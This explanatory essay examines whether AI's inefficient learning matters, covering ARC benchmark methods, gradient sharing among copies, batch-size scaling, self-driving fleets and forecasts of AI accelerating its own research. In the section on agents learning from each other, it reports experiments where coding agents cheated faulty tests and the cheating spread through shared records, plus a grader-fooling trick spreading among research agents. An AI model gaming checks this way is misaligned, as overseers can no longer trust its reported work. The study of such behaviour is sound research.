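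Ord's calculation may be right about one way of scaling, but developers raised scores on ARC-AGI-3 from 0.5 to 99.9 percent in six months without using five times the world's electricity. The missing data are also less of an obstacle if a model can learn to operate an obscure machine by trying its controls. That doesn't work for psychotherapy, where a wrong experiment can harm someone. Astra's success also reveals very little about video, because ARC-AGI-3 uses coloured grids to make seeing easy.

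Bouchard's hundred-game match is still a good objection. Unlike a human opponent, the ARC games don't adapt to the player, and most people finish or give up within minutes. Players have to learn fast to do well, but they don't have to build on the experience for a month.

### Learning that lasts

A new employee can use on Friday what a client said on Monday, but a language model can do this only while the conversation is still in its context. That context can't grow indefinitely, because longer contexts take more computation and condensing them loses details. Developers have three main ways to make the learning last.

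They can have the model save what it learns as notes in files and read them when needed, so the instruction from Monday's client goes into a file about that client. Notes take few resources to keep, and people can read and correct them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) gives strong evidence that notes work within a task. The system uses an openly available language model, which Frieder compressed to run on a single graphics card without internet access. For each game, it keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs, which remain available when the model's context fills up and has to be restarted. Without any training on the test games, the system scored 75.56 percent on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. A different team won the contest with 72.56 percent, according to Faisal.

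Notes have limits, though, because the model has to find the right one and apply it correctly every time. Some skills, such as riding a bicycle, are also hard to convey in writing.

The second method is to retrain the model on its own most successful attempts, collected from many sessions. ARC Prize gave a 2025 award to SOAR, which has a language model write and improve puzzle-solving programs, then trains the model on the records of that search. With SOAR, openly available models scored as high as 52 percent on the original ARC puzzles. Frieder's system records exactly what the model wrote and how probable each choice was, so that reinforcement learning can use the records later. In one ARC-AGI-3 entry, weights trained this way replaced the original ones after six hours. Frieder credits the overall results to many complementary choices, so they are only weak evidence that retraining helps.

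Retraining can teach a model habits that can't be written down as notes, but it is slow, and someone has to decide which attempts were good. Because a model uses the same weights for many tasks, retraining it on one client's invoices may also make it worse at something unrelated. Developers usually reduce this problem by mixing in older training material, which takes more computation.

The third method changes the weights during the task. Before answering a puzzle, the program trains briefly on the examples that come with it, often adding copies that are rotated or recoloured. Such methods reached 53.5 percent on the first set of ARC puzzles in the foundation's 2024 contest. In 2025 a team from Nvidia combined them with artificial training puzzles and won with 24 percent on the harder second set, at 20 cents per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

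Even very small networks can learn this way. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained one from scratch in an hour and a half on a single consumer graphics card. The network had never read any text. It learned from about a thousand puzzles, including the examples, but not the answers, from the puzzles it would be tested on. It got 44 percent right on the first set and 7 percent on the second. Faisal reports that by December 2026, a network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had scored 35.69 percent on the second set's public leaderboard. So changing weights doesn't always require enormous amounts of data. But these puzzles come with clean examples and correct answers, which a new employee rarely gets.

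Doing well on one puzzle after a quick update is also much easier than accumulating a year of such updates without losing older skills. The ARC games could help measure this. An AI could play all 55 in a row, keeping its notes or changed weights, while people played them over several weeks. The organisers could then compare how much each had improved by the last game. They plan instead to use ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, to test whether AI can invent new ideas.

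## Does it change the picture that copies can share what they learn?

Copies of a machine can collect experience in many places at once and combine it, so they can learn a skill far faster than one machine could. Their owner can also spread the cost over an enormous number of users. But sharing doesn't reduce the total experience they need, and for some tasks the copies have little to share.

In his Scientific American article, Kurzweil writes that if he learns French, he can't download that knowledge to anyone else, because it consists of intricate patterns of connections among brain cells that nobody can copy quickly. He says machines will immediately share what they learn with billions of other machines. In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview on the business writer Tom Peters's website, he estimates that computers can share knowledge a million times faster than people can by talking.

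Kurzweil's French example is about copying a skill that one machine already has. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued since 2023 that copies can also learn together. The abstract of his talk *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* describes thousands of identical agents that study thousands of different datasets and then average the changes to their weights. A summary of one of his lectures, published on the website Stellar Moments, compares this to a thousand students who each take a different university course and all end up knowing what every course covered.

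Hinton supports the argument by counting bits. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange roughly a trillion bits each time they average their changes. A sentence carries about 100 bits, so the copies exchange about ten billion times as much.

The number of bits sent is a poor measure of how much was learned, though. Suppose the copies have read 17 million tokens between them, a realistic amount for one round. At four bits per token, the text contains about 70 million bits. The changes to the weights can't contain more information about the world than the text did, even if sending them takes a trillion bits. 100 bits can also be very useful to people who already know most of what they need, as when a colleague tells them which of two forms to use.

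In a television interview with Scott Pelley, quoted by Digital Scholarship, Hinton also says that a chatbot with a trillion connections knows far more than a person with 100 trillion. He infers that it has a much better way of getting knowledge into its connections. This may be true of knowledge per connection, but it doesn't show that the chatbot learns more efficiently, because it also read far more. Hinton estimates that chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person, but leading models train on at least 100,000 times as much language, so they still learn less per word.

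### How copies average what they learn

All the copies start with identical weights, and each gets different examples. For every weight, a copy calculates whether a small increase or decrease would reduce its error on its examples, and by how much. Together, these numbers are the gradient. The copies average their gradients and all make the same change to their weights, so they are still identical when the next round begins.

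Suppose one weight is 0.40 in three copies. The copy reading French novels would raise it by 0.03, the one reading tax law would raise it by 0.01, and the one reading chemistry would lower it by 0.01. The average change is +0.01, so the weight becomes 0.41 in all three.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, write the average as

G = (1/B) × Σ ∇Lᵢ(θ),

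where B is the number of examples, θ is the set of weights and ∇Lᵢ(θ) is the gradient for example i. Every gradient in the sum uses the same θ. The result is therefore exactly what a single machine would get if it worked through all B examples itself before changing anything. A thousand copies that learn this way are mathematically one learner with a thousand times the processing power.

Averaging the copies' weights breaks down once the copies have drifted apart. Imagine a network with a single weight w, whose error is (w² − 1)². The error is zero when w is either 1 or −1. If one copy has settled on 1 and another on −1, their average is 0, which gives an error of 1. Real networks have a similar problem because many of their parts are interchangeable. One copy may use one group of weights to recognise dates while another uses the same group to recognise names, and averaging them can ruin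 both abilities.

Two copies that have spent months adapting, one to a hospital and one to a law firm, may therefore be unable to merge what they have learned. They can still learn from each other by exchanging text or imitating each other's answers. Hinton describes such imitation as slow and painful, although he is writing about low-power analog computers, whose weights suit only one piece of hardware.

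Copies of a model already share what they learn by averaging their gradients, a method engineers call data parallelism. It was very common by 2018, according to McCandlish and colleagues, and Hinton himself credits it for how much GPT-4 and Gemini know. Today's models benefit from it and still needed trillions of tokens. A forecaster who starts from their current abilities and adds a bonus for sharing therefore counts the benefit twice.

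### How many copies can usefully learn at once

Averaging works for the same reason an opinion poll does. The change to the weights computed from a single example is partly noise, but the noise cancels out over many examples. After a few thousand, the average may already point in nearly the right direction, and adding another million makes little difference.

Engineers call the examples they average before each update a batch. McCandlish and colleagues found a simple relationship between the size of the batch, the number of updates and the total number of examples a model needs to reach a given level of performance:

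updates = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

examples = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

S_min is the minimum number of updates needed, however large the batches are. E_min is the minimum number of examples needed, however long training takes. The critical batch size, B_crit, is E_min divided by S_min.

| Batch size, compared with the critical size | Updates, compared with the minimum | Examples, compared with the minimum |
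|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 101 | 1.01 |
| 1/10 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

Well below the critical size, adding copies makes training much faster and takes few extra examples. Going from a hundredth of the critical size to a tenth makes training about nine times faster and takes only 9 percent more examples. Going from the critical size to 100 times that size takes 50 times as many examples but cuts the number of updates by less than half.

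Extra copies can bring training close to the minimum time, but they can't reduce the number of examples the learner needs below E_min.

Later research has changed some details. The formula implies that a batch of one example makes the best use of data, which is wrong in practice. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, found that the formula fits language model training well except when batches are very small. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found a bigger problem with the formula when the learning rate stays constant for most of training, as it does in a schedule many developers now use. Small batches then need less data to reach a mediocre result but more to reach a good one, so some intermediate size uses the least data.

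A larger batch can therefore somewhat reduce the experience needed to learn. The reduction comes from averaging more examples before each update, which a single machine could also do, only more slowly than many copies working at once.

The critical size also varies a lot. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured it for OLMo, a family of open language models, by restarting training from saved versions with different batch sizes. It was close to zero at first, grew quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. They then trained a model with batches that grew accordingly, and it did slightly better than the original with 43 percent fewer updates. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) reports a critical size of only about 570 for a model trained on records of users'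 activity.

Suppose a billion of Kurzweil's machines were copies that studied together, each reading one document before every update. With OLMo's figure, the formula gives a total of about 240,000 times the minimum amount of text, and about half as many updates as 4,096 copies would need. This is a rough estimate, because Merrill and colleagues define the critical size a little differently.

Longer training can use more copies. Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical size grows with the amount of data and doesn't depend on the size of the model. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, estimates that with ten times as much data, the best batch is about 3.7 times as large, so the number of updates still grows by a factor of 2.7. Since each update has to wait for the one before, a model that needs more data also takes longer to train, even with as many copies as it can use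 efficiently.

Copies are especially useful when feedback is noisy. In a complicated game, for example, a player may win despite several bad moves, so one game gives little information about which moves were good. McCandlish and colleagues expected critical batches to be larger for such tasks. They mention an OpenAI program for the video game Dota 2 that learned from batches of over a million time steps, with tens of thousands of games running in parallel.

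Copies can also gather experience faster than one machine. In the made-up example at the start, the wasteful learner needed a million examples, which took 23 months to arrive at one a minute. If a thousand copies each collect one example a minute, they will have a million in about 17 hours. They still need 10,000 times as many examples as the frugal learner, but this may no longer matter to anyone waiting for the result. If only 10,000 examples exist in the world, a thousand copies will fail just as one would.

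### Paying once for an expensive education

After training, an AI developer can run as many copies of a model as its computers allow. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel imagines a person who has to read all the public code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would train such a person, who would reach retirement age with most of the code unread and, even if they finished, could work on only one project at a time. A model that needs just as much code to learn can still be an excellent investment, because it can read many files at once and its copies can then work for many people.

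Here is an example with invented numbers. Training one bookkeeper costs $10,000, and each bookkeeper serves 50 clients, so the training costs $200 per client. Teaching a model the same skill costs $500 million, or 50,000 times as much as teaching one person. These figures leave out wages and the cost of running the model.

| Clients | Bookkeepers needed | Cost of training them | Training cost per client, people | Training cost per client, model |
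|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100 | $1 million | $200 | $100,000 |
| 2.5 million | 50,000 | $500 million | $200 | $200 |
| 100 million | 2 million | $20 billion | $200 | $5 |

With 100 million clients, the terrible student is 40 times cheaper per client to educate than the good ones, but with 5,000 it is 500 times more expensive. If the model learned ten times more efficiently, its education would cost $50 million and break even at 250,000 clients instead of 2.5 million. So learning efficiency determines how common a task must be to be worth teaching to a machine.

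This is a strong argument against treating data efficiency as a requirement for economic impact. Many people do much the same office work. But many jobs also include tasks that only a few people do, such as maintaining a machine of which 30 exist, or that differ between workplaces. A model may be able to learn a firm's filing system from a page of notes. If it needs retraining instead, that firm has to pay the whole cost.

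Tasks that keep changing are a problem too. Suppose the tax rules in the example change every year. A bookkeeper takes a $500 refresher course, which costs $10 per client, while the model needs $50 million of new training. Updating the model is cheaper only if it has more than five million clients, twice as many as it needed to justify the original training.

Patel thinks developers can train AI in advance for more of some jobs than others. Bank tellers and travel agents, for example, did work predictable enough for older technology to automate. He thinks software engineers regularly face problems unlike anything in the training data, and he would bet that demand for them will be higher in 2028 than it is now, partly because AI makes them more useful.

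Sharing also does little to speed up experiments that have to happen in sequence. If a project needs ten two-month experiments, and the design of each depends on the previous result, it will take 20 months however many copies work on it. In principle, the copies could run every possible follow-up at the same time. If each experiment has three possible results, that would take 29,524 experiments instead of ten, and the project would finish in two months. But they would have to know every possible result, and which experiment should follow it, before the first experiment began. Researchers often can't know this, because an unexpected result may give them the idea for the next experiment.

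### What self-driving fleets needed

Self-driving cars are a good test of the sharing argument because their makers have pooled experience on a huge scale. A company trains its software on recordings from its fleet and can then send the new version to every car, whereas a student driver's lessons don't help anyone else.

She needs only about 20 hours of practice, by Patel's estimate. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on public roads without human drivers, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion with its software under their supervision. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the comparison looks like this:

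| | Hours of driving | Compared with 20 hours of lessons | Compared with 16 years of waking life plus lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 6.7 million | 330,000 times | 75 times |
| Tesla | 330 million | 17 million times | 3,700 times |

Patel says the companies have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much data as a teenager, even counting the teenager's 16 years of life. Tesla's total fits that range, but Waymo's road miles alone do not. Waymo has also trained its software on billions of simulated miles, which could make up the difference.

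These ratios don't show how much driving the software needed. A fleet keeps adding miles after it has learned to drive, and much of an ordinary journey is too uneventful to teach it anything. The teenager and the cars also reach different standards. A new driver is much more likely to crash than an experienced one, while Waymo's cars have to be safe enough to carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

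Still, pooling made up for a lot of inefficiency. Tesla's customers covered 10 billion miles within a few years, a distance that would take one car driving day and night at 30 miles an hour about 38,000 years.

Pooling also gave the companies examples of rare events. If a certain kind of accident happens once in ten million miles, most people will never see it, but Tesla's fleet would have encountered it about a thousand times. A fleet can therefore learn things that even a very efficient solitary learner couldn't, because that learner would have no examples.

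Byrnes's critic on LessWrong responds to the whole comparison by arguing that the cars need so much data because the network in each car is thousands of times smaller than a brain. More miles and better simulations can bring such a network closer to the best driving its size allows, but the critic thinks fully solving the problem may take better hardware in the car.

It's hard to say how much of the gap this explains. The Chinchilla formula implies that an infinitely large model could match a small language model trained on far more text than its size calls for, using nearly 180 times less data. If something similar is true of driving, size could account for much of a 3,700-fold difference but very little of a 17-million-fold one. Which ratio is fairer depends on how much of driving people learn before they start to drive. Nobody has published a test of the critic's theory with a brain-sized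 network, which would be too large to fit in a car.

Car fleets also show that learning a task can take a long time even when copies pool what they learn very quickly. Tesla has had millions of cars to learn from, but its customers still have to supervise them.

### What agents learn from each other after release

Apart from occasional retraining, copies of a released language model generally share what they learn through text, such as a common file of notes or a record of finished work, rather than by averaging their weights. Text carries far fewer bits than a full set of weight changes, but it works between copies that have diverged and even between different companies' models.

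A single example in such a record can change what other agents do. The best evidence for this is about cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. The agents had to write programs, but each program had one faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. An agent could submit honest code that failed, report the faulty test, or break the instructions by writing code that gave the expected wrong answer.

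Only 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could see the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. One example was usually enough to lead an agent to cheat. In one experiment, it raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent. In another, every agent that cheated wrote its own code instead of copying its teammate's word for word.

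The agents picked up both a way to cheat and a sign that cheating would be accepted. When Vaid kept the cheat the same but added a line saying that an audit had reversed its acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. Even with no teammate's work to look at, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. The models may have already known how to cheat, so the results are weaker evidence about how quickly agents learn new skills from each other.

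Catching cheats didn't stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents who then saw the rejected work still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. Where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating on the first problem rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the others. According to the technology site tbreak, a paper submitted in September 2026 describes a similar case outside these experiments, in which a trick for fooling an automatic grader spread through the shared library of a group of DeepMind research agents.

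Useful information spread too. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. With one warning from an honest agent in the team's chat, 12 did, and with two warnings, 2 did. Warnings were less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. Behavior also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Agents didn't always keep what they had learned. Those that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents whose first problem came with an empty record. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39 percent. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. So notes seem to pass on only part of what an agent has learned, which limits the spread of bad habits but could also limit the spread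 of good ones.

Putting shared experience into the weights would make both the good and the bad parts of it last. If a developer trained its next model on work that an automatic check had accepted, some of the cheats could end up in the training data. Every copy of that model could then start out with the habit of cheating, without ever seeing a teammate do it.

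## Would inefficient learning stop AI from speeding up its own development?

Inefficient learning hasn't stopped AI from speeding up AI research so far. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because its own models were doing some of the work. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement). It is much less certain that such models can discover how to learn as efficiently as people do.

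Forecasts for human-level AI now depend heavily on whether AI can speed up its own development. The known ways of using extra computation to reduce the data a model needs cut it by a factor of about ten, which leaves most of the gap between models and people. Human researchers might take decades to find an algorithm that closes this gap, but AI systems might need only a year or two if they can take over the search. A forecaster who believes this needs to estimate when AI will be good enough at research to find the algorithm, but doesn't need to know what the algorithm is.

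### Can an inefficient learner invent an efficient one?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel points out that the AI companies' plans are circular. The companies intend to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers work out how to learn from less data. But those researchers will be models that need enormous amounts of data to learn a new skill.

This is awkward but not contradictory, because a wasteful searcher can find an excellent algorithm if it can try many and tell which ones work, as evolution did. In the Slowrun contest, for example, someone can test a new idea by training a model for an hour and getting a single score, the loss on unseen text. An AI that had one good idea in a thousand could still make progress there, given enough chips.

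Patel at first left this question open, but by November he had decided that AI could speed up its own development. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicts that AI will be as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. His main evidence is mathematics, where models solve famous problems through persistence and by connecting ideas from distant fields, although they have shown little sign of asking deep new questions. He thinks this weakness matters less in AI research, because a company wants methods that work, even without a theory of why they do. He also mentions the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that people could have invented the transformer two years sooner.

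Cindy Wu objected that the hard part is choosing a measure of progress that a model can't cheat. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, suggests several, including loss on unseen text, how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether an AI that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity.

These are reasonable measures, but the quick ones cover only some kinds of learning. GPT-6 Astra mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but the next day it still can't build on what it learned. To find out whether a new algorithm lets a system improve at a job for a year, researchers have to give every version they test a year's worth of real or simulated experience, which makes the search much slower than Slowrun's.

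Patel also replied to the worry that most progress comes from better data, which AI can't simply invent. He and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared public text collections and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that the data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than the designs did. Most of the better data came from improved filtering and synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can produce without much expertise in other fields. An automated researcher could presumably do the same. But the study covers only pretraining, and Patel's original complaint was mainly about the expert demonstrations that companies buy from lawyers and bankers for later stages of training.

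### Which data could run short?

In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson, who revised Cotra's model in 2023, makes the most detailed case that inefficient learning won't stop AI from speeding up its own development. He expects companies to scale up current methods until AI matches people at AI research. AI systems would then rapidly improve AI software inside data centres, in a software intelligence explosion, and after that learn the rest of the economy's jobs.

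He defines the start of the explosion as the point when a company would make about as much progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. Because people and AIs have different strengths, he guesses that the two together might then make ten times as much progress as the people alone.

Davidson says data can fall short in quantity, quality or coverage. Suppose a company wants a model to build financial spreadsheets. The company may have too few examples, or thousands made by mediocre students. Or it may have excellent finished spreadsheets but no record of how anyone built them, in which case the data don't cover the skill at all.

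He doesn't expect the amount of data to be a problem during the explosion. Better software gets the same ability from less computation and less data, so this kind of progress doesn't require a growing supply of data. Researchers can also use the same data in every experiment, as Slowrun's competitors do.

Gaps in training data could be a bigger problem before the intelligence explosion begins. AI companies have plenty of code to train on but few records of good research judgement. If reinforcement learning continues to generalise poorly, they may have to create training data for most parts of a researcher's job. Davidson accepts that this could significantly delay the automation of AI research, and is confident only about what happens afterwards.

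### Why a learning algorithm might work outside the data centre

Davidson argues that a learning algorithm developed on computer tasks could also be useful in a hospital or a factory. He thinks people who doubt this confuse trained networks with the methods that train them. A network that has learned only chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm can train networks to master either game. Researchers designed the transformer to process text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Similarly, people study string theory using learning abilities that evolved for life on the savanna.

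The distinction answers many complaints about how badly neural networks generalise. However, the examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because these algorithms are famous partly for having transferred so well, while the many methods that worked on only one benchmark get little attention. AlphaZero also moved only between games with fixed rules and clear winners, which are fairly similar tasks.

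Davidson proposes a sensible way to catch learning methods that don't generalise. AI researchers would develop a method on some digital tasks, such as coding and maths, then test it on very different ones, such as accounting software, government IT systems and the game World of Warcraft. They would keep only the methods that passed, and would try a few physical tasks as well. Human learning evolved without being tested on subjects like string theory, but people can still learn them.

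An efficient algorithm would still need some experience of each job. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore head cameras, they would collect about 300 years of experience in four months. Firms might refuse because their private data often protects them from competitors, but an AI company could offer each firm a model that nobody else may use. Davidson guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

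The recordings would be of limited use without the new algorithm, since existing kinds of model learned almost no language from children's head-camera videos. The whole last phase therefore depends on the explosion having produced an algorithm that can learn from the same messy data people do.

### Data that no person can provide

Davidson thinks two problems will slow the explosion itself. One is that data matching the best human work will stop being useful once a model is better than the experts, and the AI will then have to create better examples than any that exist. AI companies currently improve their data by bringing it closer to what the best people can do. They filter out bad text, pay former investment bankers to build financial models, and have AI reproduce complicated software that people have already written.

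AI that learns inefficiently can still surpass people in at least some fields. Reinforcement learning has already taken models past human level in parts of mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. In other fields, a model could think for much longer than usual and train on the result, though this takes a lot of computation.

Davidson calls the other problem a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the transformer because they have read millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs about it. If an AI invents a replacement, it will have only its own notes to read. Human experts can learn a new method from one good paper, but a model that learns inefficiently can't, so it may be worse at using its own invention than at using the older method. Its developers would have to generate many varied examples, or pass over some promising ideas because they take too much work to teach.

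Inefficient learning directly slows the search for more efficient ways to learn. The slowdown may be smaller for models that learn well in context, such as Astra, which worked out unfamiliar games without tutorials. But a new training method is far more complicated than a game on a coloured grid, and its effects can take weeks to appear.

### The difference between a delay and a stop

Davidson expects these problems to slow the explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Even if each step takes 50 percent longer than he would otherwise have thought, each can still be shorter than the one before. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

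A simple model shows what his argument requires. Let r be the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency whenever the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling in efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one. Suppose also that doubling the software's efficiency doubles the amount of research the AIs do per month. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2

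times as long as the one before. If r is greater than 1, this ratio is below 1 and progress accelerates. If r is less than 1, progress slows down. The values below are invented, and the first doubling takes six months unless the table says otherwise.

| | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1.5 | 21% shorter | 2 years 2 months |
| r = 1.5, but every step takes 50% longer | 21% shorter | 3 years 3 months |
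| r = 1 | the same | 5 years |
| r = 0.75 | 26% longer | 17 years 6 months |

A constant handicap delays a thousandfold improvement by about a year. Halving r from 1.5 to 0.75 delays it by more than 15 years and ends the acceleration. Davidson's conclusion therefore depends on the handicap staying roughly constant. If useful data became harder to make with each generation of AI, beyond the difficulty that r already includes, the effect would be more like the bottom row.

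The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such acceleration could last. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. For example, keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. But the growing difficulty of finding ideas is not enough to stop an explosion. In the top row of the table, each doubling takes 59 percent more research than the last, but progress still accelerates because the amount of research the AIs do per month doubles each time.

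Thorstad also argues that one bottleneck is enough to slow growth, as in Amdahl's law. The most likely bottleneck in AI research is computation for experiments. A million automated researchers would slow each other down if they had to share the chips that a few thousand people use now.

Davidson concedes a version of this. Some improvements in algorithms pay off only when developers also train larger models on more data. For example, models trained on small datasets barely develop in-context learning, so researchers who experimented only with small datasets might never have discovered it. During a software explosion, by definition, the supply of chips grows slowly. Davidson suggests that algorithms might improve only half as fast if training runs stayed the same size, which would halve r and could "very plausibly" block the explosion.

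He classifies this as a shortage of computation rather than data, which is fair. But it also means that processing power could determine how soon AI learns efficiently, even if what AI lacks is an algorithm.

### Reed and McIntyre on the slow parts of research

Some of the best objections to Davidson's view came from people the news site Transformer interviewed before his essay appeared. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that AI research consists of many skills that each take experience to learn, such as designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters. Much of what researchers know isn't written down. Some of what they need to know depends on studies that nobody has done yet, and more efficient learning can't make up for the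 missing data.

Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, describing their work aloud and answering the AI's questions. He thinks the AI would first need months of recordings, the first attempt would fail, and the developers would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. Many such delays could add several years to the process. He also suspects that an otherwise excellent automated researcher would be bad at inventing a new paradigm.

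The chip factory is a weak example against Davidson, because the intelligence explosion he describes doesn't require better chips. The point about inventing paradigms is much stronger, because an algorithm that learns like a person might well require a new paradigm. Davidson answers that AI could search for new approaches in parallel on a huge scale, and that there are other routes, including better in-context learning and synthetic data. He isn't sure that training a network from scratch will ever match human learning efficiency.

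Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, a company that builds practice environments for reinforcement learning. He says the supply of human expertise severely limits this work. One of his projects teaches models to resist hidden malicious instructions, which requires hiring from a limited pool of experts at attacking AI systems. He thinks raw recordings of people at work are too unstructured for current methods, and that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

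McIntyre describes the methods of 2026 and acknowledges that they could change. His experience is good evidence that the period before the explosion could last longer than the companies hope. It is weaker evidence about AI systems that do research and can build such environments themselves.

### How good AI is at AI research now

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to METR (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it now doubles about every 3.6 months and that the best public models have reached 27 hours. If that continued, models would manage a month's work by September 2027 and a year's work in the autumn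 of 2028. At the older rate, they would reach a year's work in mid-2030.

These are mostly software tasks whose results a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tried tasks that depend more on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of those tests useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

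Ordinary work inside AI companies also seems to be harder for models than benchmark tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections from METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. The projected length of tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If the 33-fold difference stayed constant, performance on everyday work would lag about 18 months behind the benchmark, but Naam says the difference is growing.

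Choosing good experiments is especially important if computation is scarce, and the results for this skill are better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Opus 5.5 used experimental computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

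If the result holds in larger projects, automated researchers could get more than twice as much out of the same chips, which would ease Davidson's most worrying bottleneck. But someone first has to define the goal against which to measure efficiency. Models are worse at judging which projects are worth doing. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimates that human researchers agree with the test's preferred answers 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

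In tests at Epoch AI, Hong found a similar weakness on the organisation's own research tasks. Models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. These habits would hinder a search for a fundamentally new learning algorithm. But a company can run thousands of copies and discard nearly everything they produce, as long as it can easily recognise the rare good idea.

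The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It compared the company's recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and estimated a speedup of roughly 2 times, with a range from 1.3 to 3. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

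Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks that more computation for experiments probably explains part of the speedup, if it is real. He also argues that the study is evidence only about automating AI research. People who expect AI to take a long time usually doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that is good at everything, because it may require data from outside AI companies.

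Davidson (2026) drew a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report*. METR's findings made him much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an explosion will follow. A twofold speedup from extra AI labour rules out a severe computing bottleneck today, but it doesn't rule out a later one, or algorithms that need ever larger training runs. Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

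### What the positions imply for 2029

If Davidson is right and AI matches human AI researchers within the next year or so, machines that learn as efficiently as people could exist by 2029. Kurzweil would have the right date, though in 2005 he expected the software to come from brain scans. The algorithm that AI finds might even need as little computing power as Byrnes expects. Existing data centres could then run an enormous number of copies at once, which is the sudden change that Shulman and Sandberg warned about.

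Reed's delays of several years would push efficient learning into the 2030s, though AI could still do much ordinary work by 2029. Nathan Lambert, who writes about language models, expects something similar in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He thinks models will be superhuman at some kinds of engineering within a few years, and that this will make experiments much easier without making the models fundamentally different.

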